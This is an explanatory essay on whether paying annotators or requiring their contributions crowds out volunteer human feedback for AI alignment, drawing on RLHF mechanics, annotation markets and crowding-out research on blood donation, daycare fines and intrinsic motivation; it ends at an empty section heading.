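# Does Paying or Requiring Contributions Crowd Out Volunteer Human Feedback for AI Alignment?

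## Who gives feedback to AI systems, and for what return?

Companies train AI systems such as chatbots partly on human feedback, meaning people's judgments of a system's outputs. A contributor might pick the better of two answers, try to coax dangerous instructions out of a model, or grade a legal memo against a checklist. Some contributors volunteer, others work for wages or for points and prizes, and many contribute without deciding to because a product collects their choices by default. Research on blood donation and other voluntary giving has raised the worry that payment or compulsion can discourage people from giving freely, which economists call crowding out. Whether this happens to feedback for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, depends first on what contributors do and what they get in return.

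Their contributions are of three kinds. Preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person preferred. Red-teaming is deliberately searching for ways an AI system fails or causes harm, so that its developers can fix them. Evaluation labor is grading or ranking AI systems to measure how good they are, rather than to train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that compares companies' policies, lists similar contributions from workers on data platforms, who help "through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

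### From a choice to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference data to train a model of human preferences, then trains a second model to give answers that the first scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. The other, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person who compared the answers preferred GPT-4's.

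From many such choices developers fit a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

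$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If GPT-4's answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the formula gives about 0.73, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer GPT-4's answer. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

Developers adjust the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one. When two answers' scores differ by 1, a vote for the lower-scored answer changes them about 2.7 times as much as a vote for the higher-scored one, so a mistaken click can make the scores somewhat less accurate.

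Then comes the training itself. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behavior holds this in check, because the reward model has flaws and unrestrained training would find them. (A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the choices themselves.)

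Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that preference data work best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative of it. Meta went through 14 stages of collection for Llama 2. Old data therefore lose value as models change, and a developer that relies on volunteers needs them to come back.

### Four terms of contribution

A good current example of unpaid feedback is compar:IA, a site run by the French Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate. A visitor types a question, reads two anonymous answers side by side and votes, and the site then shows the models' names. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, count more than 250,000 votes between the launch in October 2024 and February 2026. Voters get no money, rankings or badges, but they can use about a hundred models for free, and many visitors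 take the answer and leave without giving feedback. The July 2026 data release, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes, contains about 208,000 reactions and 641,000 conversation turns, or roughly one reaction for every three turns.

Pupils who vote on compar:IA because a lesson calls for it are not quite volunteers. Pix, a national platform for digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expect more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026.

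Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, according to Lambert. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Rates depend on expertise and reach $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A single company can buy a large volume of this work. Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

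The work can be interesting but precarious. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her content marketing job to AI when she answered an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Her team at Mercor wrote questions that users might ask, then ideal answers and long lists of criteria for what made an answer ideal. She enjoyed the work, but the project stopped two days after she started. Her next assignment, grading chatbot conversations, began on a Sunday evening 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with a second job and recent graduates, many of whom presumably do the work more out of need than curiosity.

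Points and prizes fall between wages and no pay. The comparison site Yupp, which opened in 2025, gave users credits for judging pairs of answers. In red-teaming, the usual reward of this kind is a bounty for each accepted report of a flaw.

Under default collection, users contribute without deciding to. The image generator Midjourney shows several pictures for each request, and its developers train on the user's choice, as Lambert describes. The user wants a picture, and the preference data are a by-product. Chat services can also keep conversations for training unless the user opts out.

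### What AI feedback has replaced

AI models probably give most of the feedback now, measured by number of judgments. In *Lecture 7* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate. He estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, while one from an AI costs less than a cent. The exact split between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that make them.

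*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes replacing much of the human labeling with grading by the model itself. When no rule or test can check an answer, the model in training grades it against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. This let the developers drop the conventional reward model and the extensive human labeling it requires. They still used "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

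*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared equal spending on human and AI-generated preference data for three small open models. It put the cost of a human-labeled example at about $1.30, an estimate based on what an earlier project had paid its crowdworkers, and that of a synthetic one at one to two cents. A budget of $1,000 thus bought 769 human examples or more than 50,000 synthetic ones, and at every matched budget the synthetic data did at least as well. Human data did better only at $13,000, on a test of helpfulness, for two of the three models. On summarizing texts, human data never matched synthetic data.

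Human feedback still has a role despite this finding. An AI judge scored the results, although it agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other. More important, on helpfulness, the gains from synthetic data leveled off within the first few hundred dollars of spending, while the gains from human data were still growing. A frontier AI company can spend far more than $13,000 and has no stronger model to copy from. One widely used human dataset also did much worse than another, even after standard cleaning, so it still matters who gives the judgments and how.

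Companies now ask people for feedback less often and on harder cases. Lambert notes that recent work gets the best results by sending difficult cases to humans and most of the rest to AI, that benchmarks still need human judgments to anchor them, and that the leading labs treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Demand for training data is growing, and Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

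### What a judgment is for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the judgments of annotators, meaning anyone who supplies labels or preferences.

When annotators act as an extension of the designers, they make the decisions the designers would have made if they had the time. OpenAI's researchers took this view of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. When choosing annotators, they marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

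When feedback serves as evidence, annotators know something the designers do not. This may be a fact, such as whether a dosage is correct, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members would find a joke offensive.

When feedback serves as authority, a representative group decides a question that no independent standard can settle, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy. The group's verdict carries weight because of who its members are. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature".

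Coyne's concern is the design of training, but the same three roles also require different degrees of honesty, in the sense of reporting what one actually thinks. Annotators who serve as an extension of the designers hardly need it. An annotator who privately likes the blunt answer should mark the polite one if the designers would, and the designers can catch mistakes with their own answer key. Annotators' evidence is worthless without honesty, because a doctor who guesses what the designers hope to hear only repeats their opinion to them. Where annotators exercise authority, a dishonest verdict misrepresents the public on whose behalf they decide.

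When annotators serve as authorities, or as evidence about what a community thinks, Coyne advises against using answer keys or treating agreement among annotators as a mark of quality, since people may really disagree. Designers therefore have the fewest ways to detect dishonest answers in the cases where they most depend on honesty.

### Why anyone wants volunteers

Saving money is now the weakest reason to rely on volunteers for feedback, though it is the obvious one. At $1.30 each, compar:IA's 250,000 votes would have cost about $325,000. But the same number of AI-labeled examples would cost less than $5,000, and the French government still pays for the computing that produces every answer the volunteers read.

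There is stronger evidence that volunteers broaden the feedback. French accounted for 0.16 percent of Llama 2's training text and 1.5 percent of the conversations in a large open dataset from Arena, the best-known public voting site, but it accounts for 89 percent of conversations on compar:IA. Volunteers there also ask their own questions, while hired annotators often work from a client's brief.

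Volunteers also avoid, at least in principle, the conflicts of interest that hired annotators and AI judges have. A hired annotator answers to a vendor, which answers to the company whose model is being tested, and AI judges tend to favor text they generated themselves. Contracts with data vendors often forbid publication, whereas the French government publicly releases the votes it collects.

If the point is for the public to have a say, AI feedback cannot provide legitimacy, and volunteer feedback does not provide it automatically. Authority in Coyne's sense requires a random or representative group, but volunteers select themselves. Nearly a third of compar:IA's prompts concern science, technology or education, and Termignon and colleagues caution that self-selection affects their rankings. A company also does not gain legitimacy by inviting the public to take part and then discarding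 whoever disagrees with its staff. Coyne likens this to laundering responsibility, because the designers keep control while appearing to share the blame.

### Quantity, care and honesty

Payment or compulsion could reduce the number of judgments people give, the care they take in reaching them, or their honesty. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists "Paid vs. volunteer?" among the open questions about preference data, and the answer may differ for quantity, care and honesty.

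Having fewer volunteers only makes the estimate of people's preferences less precise. Suppose again that 73 percent of people prefer GPT-4's answer about South Africa's president to the other answer, a score gap of 1. With a hundred careful and honest votes, the margin of error on that share is about nine percentage points either way, and with four hundred votes it is half that.

Now let 30 percent of the voters click at random. The share falls to 66 percent and the estimated gap to 0.67. The reward model still puts the answers in the right order, and more votes make that order secure. If instead the same 30 percent always vote for the other answer, say because they think the client wants it to win, the gap shrinks to 0.05. At 32 percent the order flips, and more votes from the same crowd only make the wrong order look more certain. (Carelessness can do this too when it has a direction, as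 when hurried readers always pick the longer answer.)

Lambert reports a rule of thumb that human preference data have a lot of noise but little bias, while AI-generated preferences have little noise but a lot of bias. Random carelessness adds noise, which a developer can offset by collecting more data. Dishonesty adds bias, and low bias was the main reason to pay a hundred times more for a human judgment than for an AI one.

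## What is crowding out, and how can it be measured?

Crowding out is an exception to economists' usual expectation that people do more of something when it pays better. The social scientist Richard Titmuss made the idea famous in 1970 by claiming that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. Around the same time, psychologists reached a similar idea by watching students solve puzzles. Researchers have since applied the term to at least four outcomes, and a payment can cause one without the others.

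### Four outcomes under one name

Economists usually ask whether total supply falls while the reward is on offer. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?* (Promberger and Marteau, 2013) explains that the economic definition covers any response opposite to the normal effect of a price, so it also includes a fine that makes people do more of what it punishes. To detect a fall in supply, researchers need only count contributions with and without the reward, ideally after assigning it at random, and don't need to know who contributed.

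Psychologists measure intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own interest or worth, by how long people continue an activity without pay. Crowding out in this sense means that, once a reward ends, people who used to get it do less than people who never did. A study therefore needs a follow-up period after the reward ends. It also needs an unpaid control group, because people tire of a task, such as solving puzzles, whether or not they are paid. Even with a control group, fatigue could explain the difference, since the paid group may have worked harder while it was being paid.

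In the third case, selection, existing volunteers leave and newcomers replace them. Totals can hide this change in who contributes. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, mention a 1973 study by William Upton in which a monetary reward brought in new blood donors but reduced donations by people who had regularly given for free. To detect selection, economists have to follow individuals over time and measure the quality of what each one gives.

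Finally, contributions may move elsewhere, which is called displacement. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* describes a survey in which donors to one cause reported that they would otherwise have given about half as much to other causes. Economists have studied displacement less than the other outcomes because measuring it requires data on several places, periods or activities, only some of which offer the reward.

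| Outcome | Who mostly measures it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Supply falls during the reward | Economists | Totals with and without the reward |
| Effort falls after the reward ends | Psychologists | Follow-up and a group that was never paid |
| Newcomers replace volunteers | Economists | Records of individuals and of quality |
| Contributions move elsewhere | Economists | Totals for several sites, periods or activities |

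### An invented example

Suppose 100 volunteers each label 10 pairs of AI answers, and 85 percent of their labels are careful, meaning they reflect considered judgment. The project then starts paying contributors. Thirty volunteers leave because they dislike this, and 50 newcomers join for the money. The newcomers each label 8 pairs, and 60 percent of their labels are careful.

| | People | Labels | Careful labels |
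|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers before payment | 100 | 1,000 | 850 |
| Volunteers who stay | 70 | 700 | 595 |
| Newcomers | 50 | 400 | 240 |
| Total after payment | 120 | 1,100 | 835 |

The project now pays 120 people and gets 15 fewer careful labels than when it paid no one, but an economist who counts all labels will report a 10 percent increase and no crowding out. No one in the example has become less careful, but the share of careful labels has dropped from 85 to 76 percent, and a manager who sees only this average might conclude that payment makes people less careful. The newcomers would have had to be careful about 64 percent of the time to make up for the volunteers who left.

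The loss is larger than 15 careful labels if the developer can't tell which labels are careful. Suppose the careless ones are random clicks. When two answers are almost equally good, the statistical value of a set of labels is roughly the number of labels times the square of the share that are careful. By this measure, the original 1,000 labels were worth about 722 careful ones and the later 1,100 are worth about 634, so the information fell by 12 percent even though the number of labels rose by 10 percent.

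The results on the other two measures depend on what happens next. If the newcomers leave when the payment stops and the 30 volunteers don't return, the project is left with 700 labels, well below where it started. If the 30 volunteers had instead moved to another site and labeled as much there, the two sites together would have 1,400 labels, 1,090 of them careful. AI developers as a whole would then have gained careful labels, even though the first project lost some.

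### Loss of autonomy

Behaviorists, who dominated psychology in the mid-twentieth century, explained behavior by the rewards that followed it. *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) recounts that they had trouble explaining play and exploration, which seemed to occur without any outside reward. In 1971 the psychologist Edward Deci tested how a reward would affect such an activity. Two groups of college students played with a puzzle called Soma in three sessions. In the second session, Deci paid only one group for each puzzle they solved. In the third session he paid nobody, and the students who had earned money spent less time on the puzzle than the others.

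Deci and Richard Ryan later made intrinsic motivation a central part of self-determination theory, a general theory of human motivation. It holds that people want to feel competent and in charge of what they do. The theory predicts that a reward will reduce intrinsic motivation if people feel controlled by it, but may increase it if they see the reward as recognition that they did well. In line with this, Promberger and Marteau report that neither praise nor an unexpected reward reduces intrinsic motivation.

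Crowding out doesn't seem to require much sophistication. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) describes an experiment in which children under two eagerly helped an adult retrieve an out-of-reach object. After the children received a toy for helping, their rate of helping fell by 40 percent.

### Overjustification

In a 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery school children who already liked to draw. One group agreed to draw to win a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. A second group drew without knowing about the certificate and got one as a surprise. A third group drew and got nothing. One to two weeks later, the researchers put the drawing materials back in the classroom and watched what the children chose to do. Those who had expected the certificate spent about 9 percent of their free time drawing,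 compared with 17 percent for the children who got nothing and 18 percent for those who got the surprise.

Children who got the certificate as a surprise kept drawing, so the problem must have been drawing in order to get it. Lepper and colleagues explained this with the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people work out their own motives partly by watching what they do, much as an outsider would. A child who draws for no reward concludes that drawing must be fun, while one who draws for a certificate already has a sufficient explanation and gives less credit to the fun. Psychologists call this overjustification because the child has more reasons to draw than necessary.

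This differs from a loss of autonomy because someone could feel entirely free when accepting a reward and still conclude afterwards that they had acted for the reward. But the two explanations predict the same result in most experiments, and the drawing study fits both.

### A spoiled signal of generosity

Other people also draw conclusions about why somebody helped, and Bénabou and Tirole built an economic model around this. A person in the model chooses how much to contribute so as to maximize

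$$U(a) = (v_a + v_y\,y)\,a - C(a) + \mu_a E(v_a \mid a, y) - \mu_y E(v_y \mid a, y)$$

The terms are as follows:

- *a* is the amount the person contributes, for example the number of labels.
- *y* is the reward for each unit. A negative *y* is a fee or tax on contributing.
- *v_a* is how much the person values contributing for its own sake, and *v_y* is how much the person values money.
- *C(a)* is the cost in time and effort.
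- *E(v_a | a, y)* is how public-spirited onlookers think the person is, given the contribution and the reward. *E(v_y | a, y)* is how greedy they think the person is.
- *μ_a* and *μ_y* are how much the person cares about looking public-spirited and about not looking greedy. Both are larger when more people can see the contribution.

Onlookers can't observe *v_a* or *v_y*, so they have to guess them from behavior. Without a reward, a large contribution is good evidence of public spirit. A reward makes love of money another possible motive, so the same contribution does less for the contributor's reputation. A higher reward therefore increases the first part of the formula and reduces the last two.

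To find out which effect wins, Bénabou and Tirole assume that the cost is *ka²/2*, where a larger *k* means that effort gets harder faster, that everyone cares equally about reputation, and that *v_a* and *v_y* follow bell curves across the population. If public spirit and love of money are also unrelated, the average contribution is

$$\bar a(y) = \frac{\bar v_a + \bar v_y\,y}{k} + \frac{\mu_a}{1+\theta^2 y^2} - \frac{\mu_y\,\theta^2 y}{1+\theta^2 y^2}$$

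The bars mark averages, and *θ* measures how much people differ in their love of money compared with how much they differ in public spirit. Leave aside the worry about looking greedy for a moment by setting *μ_y* to zero. Then raising the reward lowers giving whenever

$$\frac{\bar v_y}{k} < \mu_a\,\frac{2\theta^2 y}{(1+\theta^2 y^2)^2}$$

On the left is what a slightly higher reward adds directly, and on the right is what it takes away by spoiling the signal. Bénabou and Tirole illustrate this with an average *v_a* of 4, an average *v_y* of 1 and a *θ* of 0.2. With *k* equal to 1, the average contribution comes out as follows:

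| Reward *y* | No concern for image (*μ_a* = 0) | Moderate concern (*μ_a* = 6.7) | Strong concern (*μ_a* = 14.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 15.3 | 16.9 |
| 13 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Only people with a strong concern for their image give less when they get a reward, and the reward has to reach nearly 13 before they give as much as they did without one. A reward still increases giving among people with moderate concern, but by less than among people with no concern. Even in the last column, contributions never fall below those of people with no concern, so the reward removes some of the extra giving that concern for image had produced but does not push giving below the level without it.

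The worry about looking greedy can make even a tiny reward counterproductive. This happens when *μ_y θ²* is greater than the average *v_y* divided by *k*, which means that people care a lot about not seeming greedy and differ widely in how greedy they are. The model also suggests that a reward draws in people who value money and may drive out public-spirited people who value it less. The same exchange occurs in the invented example, but the model does not imply that the newcomers are careless.

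All this requires an audience, which a person comparing two chatbot answers alone at home hardly has. Bénabou and Tirole allow for this by treating a person's later self as an onlooker. People remember what they did better than why they did it, so they may turn down a reward to keep believing that they are generous. The model therefore applies to private feedback only through self-image. A volunteer named on a public list of contributors also has a reputation to lose.

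### A price that changes the situation

The economist Thomas Schelling worked at the White House in the early 1950s, when Friday meetings often ran late and resumed on Saturday morning. Nobody objected, because the staff felt that they and their work were important. Then the President ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared, as Schelling recalled to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes.

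The best-known experiment of this kind concerns a penalty. In 1998 Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private daycare centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents often came late and a teacher had to stay behind with the children. After four weeks of observation, six centers chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents came more than ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later the centers dropped the fine without explanation. The average number of late arrivals per center each week was:

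| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

After the fine began, lateness doubled and stayed high. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the popular reading, which is that the fine crowded out parents' sense of obligation by turning the teacher's extra time into a commodity they could buy without guilt.

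Gneezy and Rustichini's own explanation is less psychological. The contract specified the closing time but not the consequences of missing it, so a cautious parent might have feared that a center would eventually exclude the child. Parents learned from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. They couldn't unlearn this when the fine ended, which would explain why lateness stayed high.

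The evidence since then somewhat favors this second explanation. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment with records for each family. Lateness rose again, and rose further after the fine ended. The increase was largest among the families who had been late most often before the fine, who presumably had the least sense of obligation to lose. In contrast, lateness fell when a French city fined late parents at its municipal daycare centers. The city's fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, the city justified it by the burden on staff, and it could exclude the child as a last resort. Parents there had no reason to think that a small payment was all they owed for being late.

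People can also infer from an incentive what the person who set it thinks of them. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes report that in December 2001 the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a 15-day limit. Firefighters, apparently out of anger, claimed 13,431 sick days in the next year, up from 6,432 in the year before the limit.

### Small payments

Rewards can change the situation too. In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) gave 160 students a quiz of 50 questions from a university entrance test, chosen so that the score depended mostly on effort. Everyone got 60 shekels for taking part. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other three groups got a tenth of a shekel, 1 shekel or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The students without extra pay answered 28.4 questions correctly on average. Those who got a tenth of a shekel averaged 23.1, while those who got 1 or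 3 shekels averaged 34.7 and 34.1.

A second experiment used a real volunteer activity, in which Israeli high school students go door to door in pairs on certain days to collect money for charity. Thirty pairs heard a talk about the importance of the cause, 30 heard the talk and were promised an amount equal to 1 percent of what they collected, and 30 were promised 10 percent. The pairs who only heard the talk collected an average of 239 shekels, compared with 154 for those promised 1 percent and 219 for those promised 10 percent.

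Selection can't easily explain these differences, because Gneezy and Rustichini decided who got which payment. Neither can fatigue from an earlier paid session, because everyone worked while the reward was on offer. But the evidence is weaker than the fame of the experiments suggests. If payment had no effect, a gap as large as the one between no pay and the smallest pay would still appear by chance about 9 percent of the time for the quiz and 10 percent for the collection, above the usual limit of 5 percent. Much of the gap on the quiz came from students who barely tried. Eleven students with the tiny payment had fewer than 16 correct answers, compared with 6 of those with no payment. The remaining students averaged 30.7 correct answers with the tiny payment and 33.1 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

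People who set payments may not expect this. Gneezy and Rustichini asked 53 other students to act as employers who would earn 1 shekel for each question a quiz-taker got right. They could give the quiz-taker a tenth of each shekel or keep all of it. Forty-six chose to pay, which probably led to a worse result than paying nothing.

### Presence and size

The jump between no payment and a tiny one suggests that people respond separately to whether there is a reward and how large it is. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call the first effect categorical and the second marginal. They define crowding out more broadly than the other researchers cited here, as any case where a reward achieves less than it would if it didn't affect people's other motives. By this definition, crowding out can occur even when total giving goes up.

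Hwang and Bowles (2014), in *Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences*, show how to separate the two effects, using a laboratory game that Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala ran in 2008. Players put units into a common pool, and in some versions the highest contributor won a bonus. Without a bonus, a purely selfish player would have contributed 25 units, but real players contributed 37. Extending a line through the results for the low and high bonuses back to a bonus near zero gives an expected contribution of 34.6. The mere presence of a bonus therefore reduced contributions by about 2.5 units, a fifth of the 12 that players had given beyond their own interest.

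The size of the bonus had a further effect. Each extra unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31, while it would have raised those of a selfish player by 0.42. With the high bonus, real players contributed 53 units, hardly more than the 50 that selfish ones would have given. So the bonus increased contributions by 43 percent and almost eliminated generosity at the same time. (The estimate relies on a straight line through only two points, so the exact split between presence and size is uncertain.)

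The distinction affects how much to pay. A small payment is safer than a large one if the damage grows with the amount. But if offering any money at all causes the damage, a token payment is the worst choice, since it does the full harm and buys little in return. Hwang and Bowles find that a planner who understands categorical crowding out will often pay more than one who is unaware of it, because the presence of the reward has already lowered contributions, and each additional contribution is worth more when there are fewer of them.

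### How general is it?

Despite many experiments, psychologists disagree about how often rewards undermine intrinsic motivation once they are withdrawn. Promberger and Marteau compare two sets of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier experiments. One set, covering 128 studies, found that tangible rewards commonly undermine intrinsic motivation, while the other, covering 124, found that they do so only in limited circumstances. Much of the disagreement was about which experiments to include, particularly whether to include those with dull tasks. On dull tasks, rewards did not reduce motivation and sometimes increased it. Nearly all the experiments used simple activities such as puzzles and drawing, and about half involved children.

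In economics, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed 50 experiments and found that crowding out was common. Crowding in, where a reward or rule strengthens people's other motives, also occurred but was less common. Promberger and Marteau point out that the economic examples tend to involve a conflict of interest between the person who pays and the person who acts.

Crowding out is largely absent from studies of health incentives. Promberger and Marteau found no trials in which paying people to quit smoking, lose weight or take their medicine left them doing worse than an unpaid group after the payments stopped. In one experiment, students who had been paid to go to the gym kept going more often than others after the payments ended. These programs pay people for things they rarely do, so there is little motivation to crowd out.

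IZA World of Labor's review is also skeptical about crowding out in voluntary work. It attributes most of the negative findings to surveys and laboratory experiments, in which people know they are being watched and may say what sounds respectable. Studies of real behavior, in which people didn't know they were being studied, mostly found that rewards increase giving and that giving usually didn't fall below its old level after the rewards ended. In rural India, teachers whose schools monitored attendance and paid for it came to work more often during and after the program. The main remaining concern in the review is displacement.

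The objections to laboratory evidence are good but incomplete. The daycare experiments took place in the field, with real parents. And if rewards crowd out contributions by weakening what a contribution signals to onlookers, the effect depends on people being watched, so observation in the laboratory is not merely a flaw. Laboratory results may therefore be a reasonable guide to volunteers who contribute under their own names, but a poor one to people who vote in private.

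By these standards, payment is more likely to crowd out some kinds of human feedback for AI than others. Someone who returns every week to compare chatbots for fun resembles the children who already liked to draw, and payment could weaken that motive. Someone who rarely clicks the voting buttons is more like the student who rarely goes to the gym. Checking answers against a long rubric is probably dull enough for payment to be harmless, but trying to outwit a model may not be. The conflict of interest that Promberger and Marteau found in the economic examples seems more likely when volunteers give feedback to a company that profits from it than when they give it to a public project that releases the data.

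## Does paying blood and plasma donors reduce donations or safety?

Blood donation is the classic case in the debate over crowding out, and economists have recorded how tens of thousands of donors responded to offers of rewards. Modest rewards have usually raised donations or made no clear difference, although some of the gain came from people who would otherwise have given elsewhere. There is less evidence on safety, and most experiments offered small gifts to people who had given blood before, whereas the early warnings were about strangers who sold blood for cash.

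### What Titmuss predicted

In the late 1960s Britain relied entirely on unpaid blood donors, while the United States bought much of its supply. Some economists wanted Britain to consider paying too. Two of them, Cooper and Culyer, concluded that "payment for blood can be both sensible and humane" (quoted by the historian John Stewart). Richard Titmuss's book *The Gift Relationship* (1970) became the most famous reply.

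Titmuss (1971), in *The Gift of Blood*, an essay taken from the book, estimated why Americans gave the roughly 6 million units that blood banks collected each year:

| Why the donor gave | Share of units |
|---|---|
| For cash | 29% |
| As a volunteer whom a payment had induced | 4% |
| To settle a debt of blood, often under threat of a fee | 52% |
| While in prison or the armed forces | 5% |
| For fringe benefits | 1% |
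| As a free gift to strangers | 9% |

These figures leave out some 2 million donations of plasma, the liquid part of blood. Companies bought nearly all of it. With plasma included, about half of all donations were paid, and 7 percent were free gifts. Titmuss admitted that some of this was "informed guesswork". He also reported that in New York City the paid share rose from 14 percent in 1952 to 55 percent in 1966, while the free-gift share fell from 20 percent in 1956 to about 1 percent in 1966.

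Titmuss predicted that paid blood would be worse and would cost more, because commercial systems wasted more of it and had higher administrative costs. Niza, Tung and Marteau (2013) point out in *Incentivizing Blood Donation* that he did not predict that payment would reduce the supply of blood, although the popular version of his argument includes that claim. His New York figures show the share of blood that came from free gifts, which can fall while the total supply grows.

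Titmuss thought a market leaves people less freedom to give, and he considered this a moral loss regardless of its effect on the blood supply. He had little evidence about donors' motives. It included a survey from the Soviet Union, where only 72 percent of paid donors said they would continue without payment and half said they would give as often.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected to the claim about waste, saying he could not see why a commercial system should waste more blood than a voluntary one. The philosopher Peter Singer defended Titmuss and accused Arrow of reading carelessly on some minor points. Economists have since focused more on whether payment reduces supply, which is easier to test.

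### Why a paid donor might hide an illness

Titmuss predicted that paying donors would make blood less safe because safety depended on donors being honest about their health. No laboratory could then detect the agent that caused serum hepatitis, a liver disease spread through transfusions, so infected blood was discovered only when recipients fell ill. In Titmuss's phrase, "the patient is the laboratory". As little as a millionth of a milliliter of infected blood could transmit the disease. Symptoms could take six months to appear, and by then doctors could rarely trace them to a particular donor.

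Doctors therefore had to ask donors about their health and believe the answers. In *The gift* (2022), a chapter of the reissued book, Titmuss writes that the doctor "has to presume the honesty and truthfulness of the giver". Someone who gives blood to help a stranger has no reason to conceal hepatitis, since infected blood would hurt the stranger, but a donor who needs the $5 that a commercial blood bank paid for a pint has a good reason to lie, because the bank won't pay if the answer is honest.

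Payment could also attract people who were more likely to be ill. Titmuss found that commercial blood banks drew heavily on the poor and unemployed, and American doctors reported addicts who had hidden their condition. The two problems make each other worse, because the harm comes mainly from donors who are both ill and willing to lie about it.

Governments took Titmuss's warning seriously. In a policy announced in 1973, the US government blamed commercial blood for a disproportionate share of hepatitis, according to Healy's *Last Best Gifts*. In 1975 the World Health Assembly urged countries to base their blood supply on unpaid donation, but by 2006 only 49 of 124 surveyed countries had made this their standard. Britain's Infected Blood Inquiry, which investigated how patients caught HIV and hepatitis from blood and blood products, includes Titmuss's warning in its chronology of the risks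 of commercial clotting products.

The AIDS epidemic also exposed a gap in the argument, because honesty protects patients only from illnesses that donors know they have. Before there was a test for HIV, a volunteer could answer every question truthfully and still pass on the virus.

### Seven dollars in Gothenburg

Almost four decades after the book, two economists in Sweden reported an experiment on whether payment reduces the supply of new donors. Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, published in 2008, recruited students at Gothenburg University in Sweden, where blood banks may not pay donors. A nurse gave a short talk about donating. The researchers then divided the students at random among three rooms and asked whether they would take the health examination that new donors must pass, which took about half an hour including the bus ride. One group got no offer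 of money, and another got an offer of 50 kronor, about $7. The third could choose between taking 50 kronor and giving it to a children's cancer charity. The share who agreed was as follows:

| | No payment | 50 kronor | 50 kronor or gift to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (153) | 52% | 30% | 53% |
| Men (109) | 29% | 37% | 33% |
| All (262) | 43% | 33% | 44% |

Payment cut the number of women who agreed by almost half, and the charity option restored it. Chance could easily explain each of the differences among men. It could also explain the differences in the whole sample, where a gap at least as large as the one between 43 and 33 percent would appear about 18 percent of the time even if payment had no effect.

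The famous result therefore depends on splitting the sample by sex, and Mellström and Johannesson say they did not expect a difference between men and women. Looking at subgroups after the fact makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance. Niza and colleagues note that larger studies have not found the same difference. The students also agreed to an examination, a step short of giving blood, and all of them had already received two lottery tickets for showing up.

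The charity option is still the most interesting part of the experiment. Someone who takes 50 kronor can always give it away later, so offering to donate it for them should make little difference if money weakens the desire to help. A difference makes sense if people want to look generous, as in Bénabou and Tirole's signaling model, because giving the money to charity removes the suspicion that they came for it. Of the 39 students who agreed under this offer, 29 gave the money away. Students could also see one another's choices to some extent, since those who said no left the room while those who said yes stayed behind and took the bus together.

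### Lottery tickets in Zurich

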